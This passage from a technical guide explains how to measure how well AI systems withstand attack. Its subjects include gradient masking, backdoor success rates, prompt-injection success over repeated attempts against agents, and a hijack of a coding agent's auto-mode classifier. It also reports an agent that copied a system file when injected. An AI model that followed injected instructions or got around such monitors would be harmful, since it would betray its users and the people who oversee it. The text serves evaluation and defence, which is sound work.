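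Image size also affects these measures. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and attacked classifiers at each one. Attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate at higher resolutions. Testing a system on shrunken images could therefore make it look more robust than it is on the full-size images it normally handles. They also found that forcing a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any error.

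### Combining several attacks

When a tester runs several attacks, the strictest measure is worst-case robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system gets right under all of them. Suppose the example classifier gets 640 images right under a second attack, and 550 right under both attacks. Its worst-case robust accuracy is 55.0%, which is lower than the result for either attack alone because each attack causes errors on some images that the other doesn't. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this measure for four attacks and also requires the system to get the unattacked input right.

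Averaging the accuracy under the two attacks instead would give 61.9%. If the tester added a third attack that had no effect, the average would rise to 71.9%, while the worst case would stay at 55.0%. So a tester can make a system look more robust by including ineffective attacks in the average.

Silva and colleagues' tool scores robustness from 0 to 100. The traffic model scored 65 when the tool averaged over attacks and 13 when it used the most effective attack for each goal. The average included ZOO, an attack that had changed no labels.

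A tester can't pick the strongest attack in advance. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*) built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones, and found that which worked best depended on the data, the threat model and whether the target had been trained to resist attacks. Using many attacks can also change the conclusion. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes an earlier test of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

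### Why tested robust accuracy is an upper bound

A system's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right no matter which allowed change the attacker makes. No practical attack can try every change. A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

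The bound can be very loose. On the same 1,000 records, the traffic model's robust accuracy was 99.3% under ZOO but 11.3% under A2PM, so testing with ZOO alone would have made the model seem almost immune to attack.

Defences for image classifiers have often looked stronger than they were. AutoAttack, now a standard test, combines four attacks. According to Talluri, its developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack's results are themselves upper bounds on robust accuracy. Talluri mentions a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

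The accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound only if every attack counted as a success obeys the threat model. When Silva and colleagues ran the HopSkipJump attack without restrictions, it changed 81.8% of the traffic model's labels, but it put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can only hold 0 or 1. A version that produced valid records changed 42.9% of the labels.

Silva and colleagues' tool gives unrealistic records less weight, which cut the 81.8% to 0.12%. This stops impossible attacks from making the model look weak, but it can also make the model look stronger than it is. The traffic model's worst-case score was 73 under unrestricted attacks and 13 under attacks suited to tabular data. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher score comes from using the wrong attacks. It would be clearer to discard invalid records and report only attacks that respect the data's format.

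### Masked gradients

Many attacks on images use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. They move every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat. If a defence masks the gradient, these directions become useless, even though changes that fool the model still exist.

For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Most tiny changes then disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. An attacker could get around this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, then making changes large enough to alter the rounded values.

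ZOO probably failed for a similar reason. It estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes, but the traffic model is built from decision trees, whose output stays the same until a value crosses a threshold.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that many defences seemed robust only because they made gradient-based attacks fail, an effect called gradient masking, and that more rigorous tests later broke them. Developers don't always mask gradients on purpose. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, a common method for training robust models, sometimes masks gradients and makes the model look stronger than it is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree because it can be partial.

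Randomised defences cause a related problem, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Talluri describes defences that use an image generator to remove the attacker's changes. Early tests of these defences ran this random cleaning step too few times and calculated its gradients incorrectly. When later researchers fixed both problems, the apparent robustness collapsed.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives several checks that can expose masked gradients:

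- Compare a one-step attack with one that takes many steps. The many-step attack should do better, because it can correct its direction as it goes.
- Compare gradient-based attacks with attacks that don't use gradients. The gradient-based ones have more information, so they should do better.
- Remove the limit on the size of the change. The attacker can now replace the whole image, so the success rate should reach 100%.
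- Increase the number of steps, and separately the budget. Either should raise the success rate unless it is already at its maximum.

If a check fails, either the defence masks its gradients or the attack doesn't work properly, and in both cases the measured robust accuracy is unreliable. Passing every check doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the system's label for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the system labels correctly and that have such a proof. Some inputs without a proof may also be safe, because the proof method may not be powerful enough to show it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound:

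certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ tested robust accuracy

If the assessor can certify 410 of the example's images at a limit of 4 steps, the true robust accuracy at that limit lies between 41.0% and 55.0%, the share of images that survived both attacks. Better proofs would raise the lower bound, and better attacks would reduce the upper bound.

One way to get certificates is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the vote. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. The label is then safe against any change with an L2 size below:

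σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the label is safe against changes smaller than 0.64. The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, so should use a cautiously low value. The certificate applies only to the whole voting system, not to the original classifier run without the noise.

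Software that produces certificates can have bugs. Talluri reports that a test set called SoundnessBench revealed errors in three established verification programs. A tester can look for such errors by attacking the certified inputs, since even one success within the certified budget would mean something is wrong.

### AttackBench

Since a weak attack makes a system look strong, testers need to know how good their attacks are. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran them on nine image classifiers, seven of which had some kind of defence. Five of the nine were for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and four were for ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

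AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which produce an answer, and backward passes, which produce a gradient. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps, because some attacks use several passes per step. AttackBench also keeps the best altered image an attack finds, whereas many libraries return the last one.

To score an attack, AttackBench compares its accuracy-budget curve with a best-known curve. The best-known curve uses the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. If A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve, then:

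optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

The term ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that leaves accuracy unchanged. Such an attack scores 0%, and one that matches the best-known curve scores 100%. In the running example, ρε₀ is 0.92 × 16, or about 14.7. If the best-known area is 5.5, an attack with an area of 8.0 scores about 73%. AttackBench averages these scores over several models to rank the attacks.

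A few attacks came close to the best-known curve. For example, the leading L∞ attack scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks would still give a stricter test.

Different versions of the same attack sometimes had very different scores. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original code for the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. ART's version restarted from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes it needed to look for smaller changes. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's version still fooled the model on 98.8% of images, so checking only whether the attack worked at all would have missed most of the problem.

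The original code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet with an L∞ budget, APGD's original code scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The two versions used different formulas to measure the model's error. Other attacks failed even the simplest check, which is whether they can fool a model when they can change images without limit. In that test, the Foolbox library's BB attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images.

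These scores apply to default settings and a limit of 2,000 passes. Someone who runs ART's version of APGD at a single fixed budget might lose much less, because the extra restarts mainly interfered with the search for smaller changes. The best-known curve also depends on which attacks AttackBench included, so an attack with a score near 100% could still be far from the true optimum.

### Results on standard benchmarks

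The main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers is RobustBench. It tests models with AutoAttack, but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the figures for the most robust model in each category:

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
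| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, which makes it harder to classify even without an attack. All four models date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer ones on the leaderboard in mid-2026.

A new result should be compared with the row for the same attack budget. Wei and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 72.5% under an L2 budget of 0.5, for which the leading result is 87.28%. It is easy to compare it instead with the 75.28% in the first row, which is closer but was measured under a different budget.

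Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the drops in the table also leave out this loss. The ImageNet model's clean accuracy of 78.80% is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model, partly because the best ordinary models have different designs. Bunzel examined 186 robust models and, for 90 of them, found published results for an ordinary model with exactly the same design. These 90 were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts by an average of 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the benchmark. Someone deciding whether to use a defence needs to know this loss as well as the drop under attack.

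### Object detectors and agents

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. The usual measure of its accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the object's true box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Accepting less confident boxes finds more of the real objects but usually adds more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under a curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found). mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

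The tester can report mAP with and without the attack, but the difference may be a poor measure of whether the attacker succeeded. If a printed patch hides only the person wearing it, the detector may still find everyone else in a crowded street, so mAP barely falls. The tester should also count how often the detector missed the person wearing the patch.

For agents, the equivalent of robust accuracy is the share of user tasks they complete under attack. Talluri cites results from the AgentDojo test set in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 45% under prompt injection. That is a drop of 24 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms. AgentDojo has 97 tasks but 629 attack cases, so some of the drop could come from harder tasks appearing more often in the attacked runs. Comparing each attacked run with an unattacked run of the same task would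 remove this effect.

The relative drop in completed tasks and the attacker's success rate are different measures. An agent that notices an injection and stops working fails the user's task without helping the attacker. Another agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's, as the one in *MetaPI* did when it repaired a model and also copied a system file. The tester should report how often the agent completed only the user's task, only the attacker's, both or neither. All four figures can change if the attacker gets more than one try.

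### Backdoors

A backdoor test needs results both with and without the trigger. Suppose a classifier trained on clean data gets 92.0% of the 1,000 example images right, and one trained on poisoned data gets 91.6%. The assessor then adds the trigger, a small yellow square, to every image. The poisoned classifier labels 970 of them "truck", although none shows a truck. The attack success rate is 97.0%, while the poisoned classifier's accuracy without the trigger is 0.4 percentage points lower than that of the classifier trained on clean data.

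Measuring a backdoor attack requires both figures. The clean accuracy of 91.6% gives no sign of a backdoor. The success rate alone could come from a broken classifier that labels every image a truck, which its owner would soon notice. Evaluating a repair also requires both figures. If retraining cuts the success rate from 97% to 2% but also reduces clean accuracy to 40%, it has removed the backdoor by ruining the classifier.

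The success rate should exclude images that really show the target class, because "truck" is the correct label for them. The assessor should also test the trigger on the classifier trained on clean data. If that classifier labels 300 of the altered images "truck", the yellow square causes errors even without poisoning, and the backdoor adds only 67 percentage points to the success rate.

These measurements require the assessor to know the trigger. If the assessor has to guess, a low success rate shows only that the triggers they tried didn't work, and the model may still respond to a different one.

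## Attack effort and repeated attempts

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker made, how many queries they sent to the model, how much money and time they spent, and how much they knew about the target. For example, an attack that works once in 100 attempts costs about $1 per success if each attempt costs one cent, but about $100,000 if each costs $1,000.

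The number of attempts in an attack can differ widely from the number of queries. An attempt is one complete try at the goal, such as sending a malicious email that an agent reads while doing its job. A query is any single input to the model. An attacker with their own account might use 500 queries to improve the wording of an email, then send it to the victim once. A test that counts only attempts would record one attempt and omit the 500 queries used to prepare it.

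### Success within k attempts

Success within k attempts is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once in k attempts. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

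If p is 5%, this gives 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for 100.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show that the formula can overestimate the success rate over many attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often attacks on a tool-using agent succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured rate. For 100 attempts it gives 99%, but in the test the attacks had still failed on more than a third of the goals.

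The most likely reason is that some goals are harder than others. Gray Swan's test included leaking confidential information, producing malicious code and making unauthorised payments, and a model may resist some of these much better than others. Suppose that 63 of 100 goals have a 7.46% chance of success at each attempt, and that the other 37 are impossible. The average chance per attempt is still 4.7%, but the success rate is 34.0% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100, almost exactly matching the published results.

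If attempts on the same goal are independent and each attempt on goal i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the success rate within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all goals. This rate is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the pᵢ, because the attacker achieves the easy goals early and further successes on those goals add nothing.

Other mixtures of easy and hard goals would also fit the three rates. Some of the 37 "impossible" goals might need 1,000 attempts, so a patient attacker could achieve a success rate above 63%.

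The design of the test may also explain part of the gap. Gray Swan took its attacks from a public competition and selected ones that had worked on several models. If many of them use the same trick, a model that resists one will probably resist the others, so 100 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. This could happen even if all the goals were equally hard. Readers can't distinguish the two explanations from the three published rates, but they could with a record of which attack succeeded on which goal.

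Two other effects raise the measured rate. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance at each new attempt. The judge's false positives also accumulate. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, 100 attempts per goal will produce at least one false success for about 63% of goals, even if no attack works. A person should therefore check the reported successes for each goal. Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment in a test of its browser agent and used a model as the judge. It acknowledges that the judge may report false successes, so the results may understate the agent's robustness.

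A tester who has made many attempts on each goal doesn't need the formula. If c of n attempts on a goal succeeded, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five successes in 100 attempts, the result for k = 10 is 41.6%. The tester calculates this for each goal and averages the results, which allows for differences in difficulty. The method assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, so it is unsuitable for an attacker who improves with practice. In that case the tester should record when the first success on each goal came.

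Which success rate matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one company's customer list can keep trying, so the rate of success within k attempts is the better guide. Someone who hides instructions in a public web page makes one attempt on each agent that reads it, so the single-attempt rate is more useful. If that rate is 0.3% and 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker can expect to hijack about 30 of them.

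### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack using knowledge of the particular system and its defences. A fixed test set contains attacks prepared in advance and used unchanged on every system. Anthropic calls reliance on fixed sets a common pitfall, because a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, as can happen with image classifiers that have masked gradients.

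For its own adaptive tests, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan attack tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human input. Shade had up to 200 attempts to refine each attack. The table compares some of the results with the formula. In extended thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers. None of these runs used additional safeguards.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Within 200 attempts | Formula for 200 |
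|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | over 99.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 29.9% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |

The formula gives too high a rate in every row, even though Shade can learn from its failures. Differences in difficulty probably have a larger effect than the learning. The one-attempt rates may also not be the results of first attempts. All four coding rates for 200 attempts are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 scenarios. One attempt at each could give 0% or 2.5% but not 0.3%, so Anthropic probably averaged many attempts per scenario. If that average includes later, improved attacks, the chance of success on a first attempt is lower than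 the one-attempt rate.

The computer-use rates for 200 attempts also appear to come from a total of 14 scenarios, so one scenario changes the result by about seven percentage points. Extra safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, but success within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is probably a single scenario, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards did any harm. More likely, they slow an attacker down without stopping one who can try 200 times.

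Adaptive attacks don't always produce higher success rates. Gray Swan's ready-made attacks reached 63% within 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, while Shade reached at most 17.5% within 200 in the coding test. The tasks differed, so these figures don't show which method is stronger, but they show that a fixed set of well-chosen attacks can be a demanding test. Fixed sets also make comparisons easier, because testers can run the same attacks on two models, or on one model before and after an update. However, they become less informative with age, because once a developer has seen the attacks, good results may show only that the developer fixed those particular problems.

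An adaptive test can become outdated too. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in the computer-use test, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. About ten weeks later, it published results for the next model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, for computer use with extended thinking, attacks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. The new model may have been more vulnerable, the attacks may have been stronger, or both. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the new attacks on the old model.

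### Results for more recent models

Reported success rates have since fallen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026. No attack on browser agents succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In a general prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. That comparison is safer than one with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 within ten attempts, which can't be reliably compared with the 2.0% because the two rates may come from different sets of attacks.

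Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a 0.41% success rate against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The meaning of 0.41% depends on whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. As a share of scenarios, it would mean that about one in 240 was vulnerable to an attacker with 200 attempts. As a share of attempts, it would mean an average of 0.8 successes per scenario, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. That figure would be lower if some scenarios were harder than others, but it could still be far above 0.41%.

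Other developers have published less about repeated attempts. VentureBeat found no rates by number of attempts in the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Gray Swan's 2025 test offers a rough comparison, with The Decoder reporting attack success rates as high as 92% against rivals of Opus 4.5 such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 had a low success rate when they came directly through the chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. A single rate covering both routes would hide the higher rates for tools and outside content, the route that matters most for agents.

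The companies have newer models than these. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### The auto mode case

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded in the 720 runs against Claude Opus 5, and the result was the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

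Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that another version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

The zero result is good evidence about the 72 scenarios, because Anthropic had not seen them and so could not have tuned its defences to them. The attacks also worked elsewhere, succeeding in 19.03% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that gave it full access. But Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is missing from the published results. Every model in the comparison therefore faced fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones, and nobody redesigned the attacks after they failed against Opus 5.

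The 720 runs, ten for each of 72 scenarios, are also closer to a test of 72 attacks than of 720. Repeating an attack shows whether it sometimes succeeds by chance, but an attacker with ten attempts would normally change something after each failure.

The test also doesn't show how much protection auto mode adds. With the permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had an average success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attack runs succeeded, which left auto mode almost nothing to block. Attacks that often succeed against the unprotected models would have tested the classifier better.

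In another test in the same document, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for the classifier's weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen. The 7% applies only to attacks designed to find failures, so it doesn't contradict the zero from Trajectory Labs.

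In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review succeeded in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%). Each scenario was run ten times, so attacks could have succeeded at least once in as few as five scenarios or as many as 42, which is 7% to 58% of scenarios. OpenAI released a new version of the review system shortly before Anthropic published the results, so current rates may differ.

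Rehberger's result shows that a person who targets Opus 5 in auto mode can find an attack that works repeatedly. It doesn't show how often attackers in general succeed, as Rehberger himself warns. Five runs are also too few to tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one. The runs tested only the finished attack, not the ideas that failed along the way, so the 60% to 80% success rate doesn't show how much work the attack took.

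The two results also concern different kinds of attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, at first presented Rehberger's work as a challenge to Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack exploited the environment the agent was working in. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes it as a sequence of small decisions that the agent made on its own. Both results can therefore be correct, but a result of zero for one kind of attack doesn't guarantee that auto mode is safe.

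Willison also notes that in a few runs the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked its command. This block may have given the attacker more time, but it would not appear in the results of a test that recorded only whether each attack succeeded.

### Measures of effort

The median number of attempts to success measures the effort a typical goal takes. In the invented mixture that fits the Opus 4.5 results, the attacker achieves 63 of 100 goals within 100 attempts. The median is nine attempts for those 63 goals and 21 for all 100, since the attacker has achieved half of them by then. Leaving out the failures therefore makes the attack look more than twice as fast as it is. If the attacker achieves fewer than half of the goals within 100 attempts, the median is unknown, and the tester should report it as "more than 100 attempts".

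Cost per success is the total spent on all goals, including the failures, divided by the number of goals achieved. If F is the cost of preparing the attack, c the cost of one attempt, N the number of attempts and S the number of goals achieved, then:

cost per success = (F + cN) / S

This figure depends on the stopping rule, which sets when the attacker gives up on a goal. Suppose that each attempt costs $0.50, preparation is free, and the attacker moves on after the first success on a goal. The same mixture then gives these expected results:

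| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals achieved | Attempts made | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 826 | $413 | $12 |
| 100 | 63 | 4,544 | $2,272 | $36 |

An attacker who doesn't mind which goals they achieve should give up early on each one and spend the money on others. An attacker who needs one particular goal may have to keep trying. The tester should use the stopping rule that fits the attacker in the threat model, and add preparation costs where they are known. Preparation can make up most of the total cost for an attack like Rehberger's, which takes skilled work to find but little work to repeat, or for Shade, whose 200 attempts draw on what its developers learned from earlier attacks.

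Stopping after the first success can also distort the success rate per attempt. In the second row, dividing 63 successes by 4,544 attempts gives 1.4%, although the average chance of success on a single attempt is 4.7%. The calculated rate is lower because the attacker makes all 100 attempts on each impossible goal but stops early on the others. To avoid this, the tester can make the same number of attempts on every goal, continuing after a success, or calculate the rate from first attempts only.

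The tester should also decide before the test when the whole campaign will end. Otherwise, they could continue until an attack works to show that the system is weak, or stop before one does to show that it is strong. For human attackers, the limit may be a number of working hours rather than attempts. The report should then give those hours, the attackers' experience, and what they could see of the system and the judge's verdicts, because attackers who learn the result of each attempt can improve much faster than those who have to guess.

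## Changes in confidence

An attack can leave a system's answer unchanged but still do harm by changing its confidence, the probability or score the system attaches to that answer. People often act on the confidence as well as the answer. A hospital may accept a confident diagnosis from a classifier but send an uncertain one to a doctor, and a lender may charge more when a model gives a higher probability of default. A test that counts only wrong labels will miss attacks that change only the confidence.

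### From scores to probabilities

A classifier first calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class k is:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a robin the scores 4.0 for "robin", 1.0 for "sparrow" and 0.0 for "truck". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of "robin" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. An attack then changes the scores to 2.0, 1.6 and 0.0:

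| | Without the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 2.0, 1.6, 0.0 |
| Probabilities | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.554, 0.371, 0.075 |
| Margin over the runner-up | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.89 |

The label "robin" is still right, but confidence in it has fallen from 0.94 to 0.55. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, sets the ratio of their probabilities. A margin of 3.0 makes "robin" about 20 times as likely as "sparrow", and a margin of 0.4 makes it only about 1.5 times as likely.

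A softmax probability of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 94% of the time. Halving all the original scores would lower the probability of "robin" to 0.74 without changing the order of the classes. Developers can therefore correct a classifier's confidence after training by dividing every score by the same number, a method called temperature scaling. They choose the number so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of examples.

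### Measuring the change

The most direct measure is the paired change in true-class confidence. For each input, the tester subtracts the correct class's probability without the attack from its probability under attack, then averages the differences over all inputs. For the robin, the change is 0.554 − 0.936, or −0.382. Measuring the top class's probability instead can hide such a drop. If an attack turns a 94% "robin" into a 94% "truck", the top probability stays the same even though the probability of "robin" has fallen to at most 6%.

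Changes in the margin are useful when probabilities are close to 1. If the margin between two classes falls from 12 to 8, the top probability falls only from 0.99999 to 0.9997, even though the attacker is a third of the way to a wrong label. The tester can also calculate the margin as the true-class score minus the highest wrong-class score, which makes it negative whenever the label is wrong. Margins are hard to compare between models because one model's scores may be on a larger scale than another's.

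Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely (1.10 nats for three classes). Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct label, so an operator can track it on a running system. But a confident error has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer.

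DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, measures the classifier's average confidence in the wrong class it chose and in the true class, both over successful attacks. High confidence in the wrong class and low confidence in the true class suggest that the attack pushed its inputs well past the point where the label changed.

Averaging only over successes can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose attack A succeeds on 20 images, with an average confidence of 0.95 in the wrong label. Attack B succeeds on the same 20 images with the same confidence, and on 302 more with an average of 0.68. Attack B is stronger, but its overall average is only 0.70 because its extra successes are on harder images. The averages also leave out the robin, because its label never changed.

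Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, found a similar problem in the platform's success rates. DEEPSEC tested defended models only with altered images that had already fooled an undefended one. For one attack, this left 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of them fooled a defended model. For a stronger version of the attack, it left all 1,000, and 16.3% of them did. The weaker attack therefore appears more than twice as effective, although it succeeded on about 52 images and the stronger one on 163.

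A tester can avoid this by averaging the paired change in confidence over every input. To compare the wrong-class confidence that two attacks produce, the tester should use only the images on which both succeeded and report how many there were.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

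ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score works on single answers. In the top-label version, the tester scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the model's confidence, squares the difference and averages the squares over all answers. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.6 and five with 0.9. An attack then changes the confidence of some answers but none of the labels:

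| | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.9 | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attack | 3 of 5 right | 4 of 5 right | 70% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| Under attack | 7 of 7 right | 0 of 3 right | 70% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.355 |

Without the attack, the gap is 0 in one bin and 0.1 in the other, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Under attack, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.9, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. Accuracy hasn't changed and average confidence has barely moved, but the classifier now assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its correct ones.

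ECE can be zero even when the confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. This would happen if the classifier gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, because 70% of them are right. The Brier score partly makes up for this weakness. It would be 0.21 in this case, slightly worse than at the start. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so the tester should use the same ones in both runs.

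Attacks that change predicted labels usually damage calibration too. ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Under attack, the example classifier from earlier sections has an accuracy of 59.8%, so an average confidence of 0.85 would mean an ECE of at least 0.25.

### Attacks on calibration

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes an image classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, without reducing its accuracy. The attack also worked against deep ensembles, which combine several networks to estimate uncertainty better.

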